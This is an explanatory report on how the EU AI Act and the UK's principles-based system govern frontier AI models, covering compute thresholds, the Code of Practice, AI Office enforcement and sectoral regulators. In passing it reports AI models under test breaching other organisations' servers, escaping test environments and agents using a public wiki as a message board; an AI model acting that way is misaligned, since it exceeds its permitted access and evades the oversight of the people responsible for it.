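# UK and EU rules for frontier AI models, and the problem of fragmented international regulation

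## What is a frontier model, and who can make rules for it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The same model can write software, answer a medical question or carry out a long task on a computer, and other firms can build it into products its developer did not anticipate. Familiar examples are the models behind Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. American and Chinese companies build nearly all such models, and people use them almost everywhere.

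The European Union regulates frontier models through the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), a horizontal statute, meaning a single law that applies to a technology in every sector. The United Kingdom has no equivalent law. It uses principles-based regulation, in which the government sets general aims and existing regulators apply them in their own fields. A state institute also tests models when their developers agree. No global body oversees either system.

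### A moving line

Writers disagree about what "frontier" means beyond the rough sense given above. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects the competing definitions. Some are based on capability relative to today's best models. Others also require that a model could pose severe risks to public safety. Governments tend to define the term by the amount of computation used in training, and a few critics dismiss it as hype.

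The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, calls a model "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the frontier as anything no more than a year behind the state of the art, and extends the term from models to systems, meaning the model together with the software around it. Under either definition, the set of frontier models changes quickly. According to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps statistics on the industry, OpenAI's GPT-4 led its index of language-model capability for roughly a year after March 2023, and no model since has led for even a third as long. If a legislature wrote a list of frontier models into a statute, the list would probably be out of date before the statute took effect.

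### Why lawmakers count arithmetic

Capability is an awkward thing to write into law. Nobody knows for certain what a model can do until someone has trained it and tested it, and tests disagree. So lawmakers have reached for a stand-in, training compute: the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. (FLOPS, with a capital S, is a different quantity, the speed of the hardware in operations per second.)

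The sum is simple enough to do by hand. A developer trains a language model by passing text through it in small pieces called tokens and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

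That is just short of 10^25 FLOP, the point at which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is in its top category, "GPAI model with systemic risk". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares this threshold with the 10^26 FLOP in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked. It also cites a Californian bill, which the governor vetoed, that instead used a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Developers often don't disclose the figures needed to calculate a model's training compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) explains that Epoch AI then estimates compute from the hardware and how heavily the developer used it or, failing that, by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows.

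The figure appeals to lawmakers because a developer can work it out before training starts, when there is still time to ask for precautions. The burden also falls on few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few can manage a frontier training run, and then only once or twice a year.

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date, though, because developers use more compute each year and also learn to build capable models with less of it. The compute behind the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). At that pace, growth covers the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds in about twenty months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that the May 2025 version of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 4 × 10^24, about a fifth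 as much. R1 therefore falls below the European threshold and GPT-4 above it, even though R1 scores 142 on Epoch's capability index and the original GPT-4 scores 126.

Compute thresholds have other weaknesses. Developers now get much of their models' improvement from reinforcement learning, a later kind of training in which the model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks, and from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found none that attaches a duty to computation after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that regulators have no independent way to check the figures developers report. Regulators can still use training compute to decide which models to look at first, as *Beyond Training* also accepts, but not to determine what those models can do.

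### Where in a model's life a rule can bite

A rule has to attach to something that somebody does, and a model's life offers five such points.

While a model is being trained, a law can require its developer to give notice, assess risks or guard the model against theft, but in practice only the state that hosts the company or its data centre can send inspectors. Once the model is trained, the developer's own staff may work with it for weeks or months before customers see it, and their tests can harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test breached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, as Nolan reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026). A rule that applies only to sales would not cover such an event. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and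 Trade Committee, lists weak controls on training and internal deployment among ten gaps in the British framework.

The third point is release. Developers often release a model through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests to the model while it stays on machines the developer controls. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 that Stanford HAI classified, 45 were released this way. The developer can still monitor for misuse, fix faults or withdraw the model, so a regulator can order the developer to act.

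Next, other firms use the model in their own systems, such as a bank's help desk or a hospital's records system. Bank and hospital regulators know these firms well and already have powers over them. But the bank did not train the model and generally cannot see inside it, which limits what its regulator can usefully demand of the bank.

The last point, which many models never reach, is publication of the weights, or trained parameters. An open-weight model is one whose weights its developer has published, so anyone can run it and nobody can recall it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that the developer's internal controls do not apply to the people who later modify, host or redeploy the model, and it treats responsibility for a harmful modification as an open question. Pierre Stock, a vice president at the French developer Mistral, presented this lack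 of control to Nolan as a selling point, saying that with public weights it is "impossible to cut off access".

How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open model at finding and exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. On that measure, a restriction that covers only closed models delays access to a given level of this skill by about half a year.

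### Who builds them

Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025 gives 50 to the United States, 30 to China and 5 to South Korea. France and the United Kingdom have one each, and the other 26 EU members have none. The count uses Epoch AI's list, whose entries are picked by hand, so the small numbers deserve some caution, but the United States and China are clearly far ahead. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that led Epoch AI's capability index came from the United States, and Chinese models followed seven months behind on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier in late 2026 as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with dozens of Chinese companies producing competitive models behind them.

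Europe's best model is Mistral Large 4, which Mistral released with open weights in October 2026. Mistral reports that it ties with GLM-5.3 at 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Mistral trained the model on a 10-megawatt cluster in France, which Stock called "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

That remark largely explains why the UK and most EU states are mainly users. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts the EU's share at nearly 5%, though its dataset covers only a tenth to a fifth of AI supercomputers. It also reports that EU start-ups drew around 6% of the world's AI start-up investment in the first half of 2024, and that European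 industry paid 158% more for electricity than American industry did in 2023. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, is based in the UK but owned by an American company. British law applies to its offices and staff, but its parent company is subject first to American law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop the majority of the most advanced models.

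### Kinds of rule

People use "regulation" loosely for instruments that differ a good deal in force.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Courts and regulators enforce it, with penalties for a breach. An EU regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state. |
| Regulator's guidance | The agency that applies a statute | Nothing in itself. Firms follow it because it shows how the agency reads the law. |
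| Code of practice | Usually officials, experts and industry together | Whatever the statute behind it provides. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but providers of general-purpose models can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. |
| Voluntary commitment | A company, alone or with others | Reputation, and sometimes the general law against misleading customers or investors. |
| Treaty | States | International law, for the states that ratify it. It normally reaches companies only through those states' own laws. |

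The AI Office is one of the two public bodies that deal most closely with frontier developers in Europe. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission can back the Office's requests with its legal powers to demand information, evaluate a model and fine its provider.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in 2023, researches and tests frontier models. It has no regulatory powers, so developers may refuse to give it access to a new model.

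The table does not rank these arrangements by usefulness. A voluntary arrangement can start quickly and let officials examine a model that no statute yet covers, whereas a statute may go unenforced for lack of staff. Voluntary arrangements are weak when the interests of companies and government conflict. The committee complains that cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

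### How a state reaches a developer abroad

States mostly enforce their rules within their own territory. Their officials can search premises, seize assets and summon witnesses at home, but they need another state's help to do so abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, where neither the EU nor the UK has the right to send inspectors.

A state does control its own market, and it can make compliance a condition of selling there, as countries have long done with imported cars and medicines. The AI Act works this way. It covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and a developer that breaks the rules risks fines and eventually the loss of its European customers. A state's leverage depends on how valuable its market is to developers. The EU, with some 450 million people, can therefore ask for more than the UK,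 with about 70 million, though a developer may choose to stay out of either market rather than comply.

This kind of authority works best when a developer releases a model. It can also cover training, since a state can demand records of how a developer trained a model as a condition of selling it. It has little effect on a model that the developer uses only in its own offices in California, and not much more on open weights that a European student downloads from a developer with no business in Europe.

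The state where the developer is based has much more control. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, citing national security (Global Trade Alert, *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic said the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including its own employees, and that it had to switch both models off for every customer to comply (quoted in Simon Willison, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

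European governments had no comparable power to require supply. A state can use control of its market to keep a product out or set conditions on its entry, but not to make a foreign company supply the product against the orders of the company's own government.

A developer can train a model in Texas and offer it the same day in France, the UK and Nigeria, but each government's legal authority mostly stops at its borders. The US government can order the developer to stop, the EU can fine it for what it sells in Europe, and the UK government can ask to test the model. This is usually called fragmentation, meaning that several bodies govern the same activity under rules that differ, overlap or leave gaps.

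## What does EU law require of a frontier developer?

A company that offers a frontier model in the EU has duties under one chapter of the AI Act. It must notify the European Commission about the model, document how it trained and tested the model, assess and reduce the risk of the model causing large-scale harm, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply.

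### The rest of the Act

Most of the AI Act deals with uses of AI rather than models. It prohibits a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them worse for it. It allows a longer list of "high-risk" uses, including ranking job applicants and deciding who gets a loan, if the supplier meets requirements on data, record-keeping and human oversight. Under the transparency rules in Article 50, the provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and a business that publishes a deepfake must label it.

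A general-purpose model has no single use, so lawmakers covered such models in a separate chapter, Articles 51 to 56. OpenAI must meet that chapter's duties for the models behind ChatGPT, and the transparency duties for ChatGPT itself. If a bank builds a loan-scoring tool on one of those models, the bank must meet the high-risk duties for the tool, while OpenAI remains responsible for the model.

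Different parts of the Act apply from different dates, some of which the EU has recently changed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, and the part that amends the AI Act became law shortly before August 2026. The table gives the resulting timetable, based on WSGR Data Advisor (a blog by lawyers at Wilson Sonsini) and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

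| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | What the Omnibus changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | February 2025 | Added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then) | Nothing |
| Enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Nothing |
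| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| High-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from August 2027 |

The bank with the loan-scoring tool gained sixteen months, but the only change for the model's developer was a new supervisor for some of its products. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* explains that the AI Office now oversees any AI system whose provider also built the underlying model, as well as systems embedded in very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most of the rest.

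### Crossing the threshold

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models has two tiers. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose, roughly, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Frontier models belong in the upper tier, "GPAI models with systemic risk".

Article 51 places a model in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Suppose an American developer plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. By the usual rule of thumb, training will take

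6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

or 3.6 times the threshold.

According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, the compute total includes the main training run and other work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. A model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP in its main run would exceed the threshold if its developer then used another 2 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning.

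The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the upper tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. In doing so, the Commission considers criteria such as the model's capabilities, its training data and its number of business users in the EU. The Commission might need this power for a model like DeepSeek's R1, which falls below the threshold although it outscores GPT-4.

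Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The example model would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through training. But the developer chose the model's size and reserved the computers beforehand, so it already knew how much compute training would use. The two weeks should therefore start before the model passes the threshold, and perhaps before training begins.

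The developer may argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the model stays in the upper tier.

### Basic duties and extra duties

Article 53 applies to both tiers. The developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must also give the firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets rights holders opt out of having their work mined for training data. It must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Article 54 also requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

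Developers who release a model, including its weights, under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two of these duties, but not from the copyright policy or the public summary. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk. A European laboratory that publishes the weights of a model above 10^25 FLOP must therefore produce the same documentation as OpenAI.

Article 55 adds four duties for the upper tier. The developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

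"Systemic risk" covers harms that come with the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the products built on a model. According to Help Net Security, the Commission lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Article 55 states these duties briefly, although they apply to very complex products. It doesn't specify how many tests are enough, what counts as "adequate" security, or how many days count as "undue delay". The Act leaves these details to a code of practice and, later, to technical standards.

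### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from companies, academics and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The first two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, help providers comply with Article 53. The third, on safety and security, is by far the longest. It is for providers of models with systemic risk and spells out their obligations under Article 55.

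A company that signs the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice first writes a framework, a standing document on how it will assess and handle risk. In it, the company defines risk tiers, based mostly on what a model can do, and states which it will accept. For cyberattacks, one tier might begin where a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

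The company then tests each new model against those tiers, with lighter evaluations at preset points during development and a full assessment before release. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. If the risk exceeds the level the company said it would accept, it has committed not to proceed until it has reduced the risk. That can mean delaying a release, restricting it or withdrawing a model already on the market. By the day of release, the AI Office should have a report explaining the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 working days later.

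The weakness is that each company sets its own risk tiers. The Code requires the company to justify them, and the AI Office can object, but there is no common level of acceptable risk for all developers.

On incidents the Code is more exact. Each period in the table runs from the moment the company learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
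| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or their escape by the model's own action | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

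A case from September 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to check whether developers meet these deadlines. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and two days later the Commission told Reuters that the company had filed an incident report. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. The Next Web had reported that OpenAI's leadership knew of the matter weeks before confirming it. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was late without knowing when it filed the report and whether the Commission regards the episode as a serious incident.

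Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

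Although Meta refused to sign the voluntary Code, Articles 53 and 55 still bind it, and it has to show by some other route that it complies. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that under the Commission's guidelines a company outside the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Signing also helps a company that faces a fine, since the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

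### What the AI Office can do

The Commission alone enforces these duties, through the AI Office. Its powers increase in severity, but it does not have to use each one before moving to the next.

Under Article 91 the Office can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents and information are not enough to assess compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The developer must then give access to the model through an API or by other means, which can include source code.

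Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to comply with its duties or to reduce a risk. At the extreme, it can require the developer to restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Before the Commission requires any of these measures, the Office can open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer may offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct.

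Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has a turnover of €20 billion, it risks a fine of up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Article 101 sets the same maximum for companies that ignore a request for information or refuse access to a model. Cornelißen also reads it this way, but Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for these failures. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

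A €600 million fine would equal roughly a week of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, based on Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2026, which works out at more than $100 million a day. A developer that seriously disagreed with the Commission could pay the fine rather than comply. Losing its European customers would probably hurt more, so Article 93 is the stronger threat against a company that sells access to its models. It is a weak threat once a model's weights have been published, because nobody can recall them.

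### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells the same model to an army and to the public still has the duties of a general-purpose model provider, because the public version is on the market.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point, and it defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. A legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) concludes from these provisions that a model its developer never meant to release may escape even the systemic-risk duties.

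Whether the AI Act applies to models still being tested was a question for specialists until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic models under test broke into other organisations' computers. The Commission began asking questions, and lawyers questioned its authority to do so. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, who said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed about testing ("We won't enforce in the testing phase") but said that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission likens such an event to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information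 Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays the Euronews report in detail.

The comparison explains why one might want a rule, but it doesn't supply one. The Act's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market. This is a commercial step that the provider chooses to take, so a break-in doesn't count. Article 2(8) does withhold the research exclusion from "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and the escape was unplanned.

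The Commission could better argue that a provider's duty to assess risks begins before release. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and it would make little sense to mention development if the duty began only on the day of release. The guidelines of July 2025 also treat later versions that a provider develops from the same large training run as one model with a single life cycle. If a company already sells a model in Europe and an improved version of it escapes during testing, the Commission can therefore argue that the company failed in a duty it already owed. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports a similar theory from Bloomberg's sources, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

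EU law is least certain about models that only their developers can use, which are often the most capable in existence. Suppose a laboratory trains a model from scratch, never sells it, and uses it to write code and run experiments. The AI Act's recitals say that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes, so long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The developer would claim that exemption, but the Commission could answer that a model used to design the company's next product is essential to that product. Both readings are defensible, and no court has ruled on the point.

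### The first four months of enforcement

In the year before August 2026, the AI Office relied on persuasion through what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. WSGR Data Advisor reports that the Office still prefers to begin with these.

The Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents providers, so he may well have seen one. Huxiu's summary gives 29 August, but that seems to be the day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests. She had already told Euractiv on 26 August that the first requests had gone out that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), which fits the earlier date.

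One set of requests went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered safety and security: how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the Office asked whether they run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The other set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright. Euractiv had found that many developers published only a thin summary of their training data or none, although the duty to publish a summary had applied to new models for a year.

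Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were not easy to answer. A company that ignores one doesn't face an immediate penalty. According to Euractiv, the Commission can then send another request, and the company risks a fine if it fails to answer that one.

At a press briefing on 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission has not ordered a recall since, but Cornelißen points out that it had not previously spoken of recalls in connection with particular incidents.

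At that stage the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and most of the August letters apparently went to companies that had not been talking to the AI Office informally. By 12 October Virkkunen had confirmed that both companies, and several Chinese ones, had received binding requests (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). According to Euronews, the Office had found the documents that the two American companies volunteered insufficient. In November it asked them for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the new questions: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what each company had changed in response, and whether new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

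According to Stanciuc's summary, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The Commission's four months of letters are similar in pace to its early enforcement of the Digital Services Act. Christoph recalls that this law began to bind the largest online platforms in August 2023, that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, and that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. In his view the proceedings still had an effect, because platforms that had treated the law as a formality began to take it seriously. Enforcement has since become politically riskier. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different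 law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Nearly every developer that the AI Office might fine for a frontier model is American or Chinese.

### Thirty-six people

The unit that evaluates frontier models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A Commission official gave Soares a similar figure of 38 for the AI safety team, and said that 34 people work in the regulation and compliance team and 145 in the AI Office as a whole. The compliance team has about one official for each of the more than 30 companies it has to question about copyright, which is only part of its job.

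Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank that campaigns for stricter enforcement, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. He adds that the officials who enforced the Digital Services Act had more staff and years of experience in competition cases, while few people anywhere are qualified to evaluate a frontier model.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which also presses for strong enforcement, draws a different conclusion from the same shortage. She told Soares that the Office should concentrate its staff on the few providers with the most capable models, and look into biological risks and loss of control before a disaster happens. This makes sense because only a handful of companies work at the frontier, and the Act requires them, rather than the Office, to do most of the testing.

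The AI Office also has outside help. In June 2026 the Commission appointed the 60 experts of the Scientific Panel (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), and in October it called a special meeting of the panel to discuss models that had escaped control. The EU's cybersecurity agency has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September, according to Cornelißen. The Office has opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, who may be its easiest source of information about what happens inside a laboratory.

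Thirty-six people can read a few companies' safety reports closely and ask good questions, but they are less likely to be able to check whether the answers are true. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Repeating a developer's evaluations takes engineers, computing power and weeks of access for each model, and the leading companies each release several models a year. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts at the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

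## How does the UK govern frontier models without a dedicated law?

The UK has no statute written specifically for frontier models. The government asks existing regulators, such as those for banks, broadcasters and medical devices, to apply five general principles to AI in their own fields. It also relies on AISI, which tests models when their developers allow it. In 2024 Labour promised a law for the most powerful models, but it has not introduced one. In October 2026 it added a clause on AI to a cyber security bill, and the clause could give ministers their first direct powers over developers.

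### Five principles

In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out the UK's approach in a white paper, a statement of proposed policy, called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The paper gave regulators five principles.

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | The system works reliably, and those responsible keep looking for risks and managing them |
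| Appropriate transparency and explainability | People can find out that AI is in use and, where the stakes justify it, how it reaches its results |
| Fairness | The system does not undermine legal rights, discriminate unlawfully or produce unfair market outcomes |
| Accountability and governance | An identifiable person or firm answers for the system at each stage of its life |
| Contestability and redress | Someone harmed by a decision can challenge it |

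The government kept the principles out of statute. It argued that rigid legal requirements would hold back innovation and soon be out of date, and that regulators were better placed than Parliament to judge risk in context. For example, a model may need no supervision when it summarises emails in an insurance office but a good deal when it summarises patients' notes.

The white paper raised the possibility that, after a trial period, Parliament would require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. That duty would not have applied to companies, and the government never introduced it. Instead, in February 2024 it asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April.

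Parliament was broadly content with the sectoral approach at the time. The Commons science committee concluded in May 2024 that it was right, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. A Lords committee wanted a little more, including powers for some regulators to investigate and impose sanctions, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. Labour kept the arrangement when it took office that July. When asked about AI and cyber threats in February 2026, the minister Baroness Lloyd began by listing the areas of law that already cover AI: data protection, competition, equality and online safety (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

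The principles have no statute of their own, so each regulator can enforce them only through the law it already applies. Data protection law has required fairness for decades, so the data protection regulator can already act on the third principle, fairness. A regulator whose statute doesn't mention fairness can only publish guidance and rely on companies to follow it voluntarily.

### A chatbot that gives bad advice

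Suppose a British bank builds an assistant on an American developer's model, and the assistant tells a 63-year-old customer to move her whole pension into one volatile fund.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has broad powers over a bank whose AI assistant gives customers investment advice. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, only authorised firms may carry on regulated activities, which include recommending a particular investment to a particular person. The FCA's rules require the advice to suit the customer and make a named senior manager answerable for that part of the business. The FCA can demand the bank's records, make it pay for an outside expert's review, stop it from offering the assistant, and fine it without an upper limit. The customer can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. All of this would also apply if a human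 adviser had given the advice.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which treat software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis, treatment or a similar purpose. An app sold for sorting urgent cases from trivial ones is a device, so its maker must show that it meets safety requirements before selling it, and the MHRA can take it off the market. A general chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims usually isn't a device, even if many people describe their symptoms to it. Two products using the same model can therefore give the same answer about chest pain when only one of them is regulated as a medical device.

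Other regulators may have an interest too, depending on what the chatbot does.

| Regulator | Main power | When it applies to a chatbot | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Conduct Authority | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | It recommends particular investments or arranges them | The bank or adviser |
| MHRA | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Its maker intends it for a medical purpose | The maker of the medical product |
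| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which a 2025 Act replaces with an Information Commission | UK data protection law, with fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | It handles personal data, as nearly every chatbot does | Whoever decides how and why to use the data |
| Ofcom (communications) | Online Safety Act 2023, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | In the Act as first passed, only if it searches the web or lets users share content with each other | The online service |
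| Competition and Markets Authority | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover | The seller misleads consumers about it | The seller |

The ICO has already taken a case of this kind against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over My AI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. It issued a preliminary notice in October 2023 because it thought Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users' privacy, especially children's. Snap redid its assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024. The ICO made demands about how Snap had introduced the chatbot but did not require changes to OpenAI's model.

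If the customer asks ChatGPT about her pension instead of the bank, she has less protection. To act against OpenAI, the FCA would have to show that the company was in the business of giving investment advice in the UK without authorisation, which is hard to prove when ChatGPT is a general-purpose product. The ombudsman deals mainly with authorised firms, so her only recourse would probably be to go to court.

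Enforcement is also difficult in practice. In a Commons debate in December 2025, reproduced by Westminster Brief, a speaker who had once worked at Ofcom pointed out that regulators can audit a service provided by people but have no comparable means of enforcement for information from AI tools. An FCA inspector can check a human adviser's files and ask the adviser to explain the advice, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently when asked again, and its developer may have changed the model in between.

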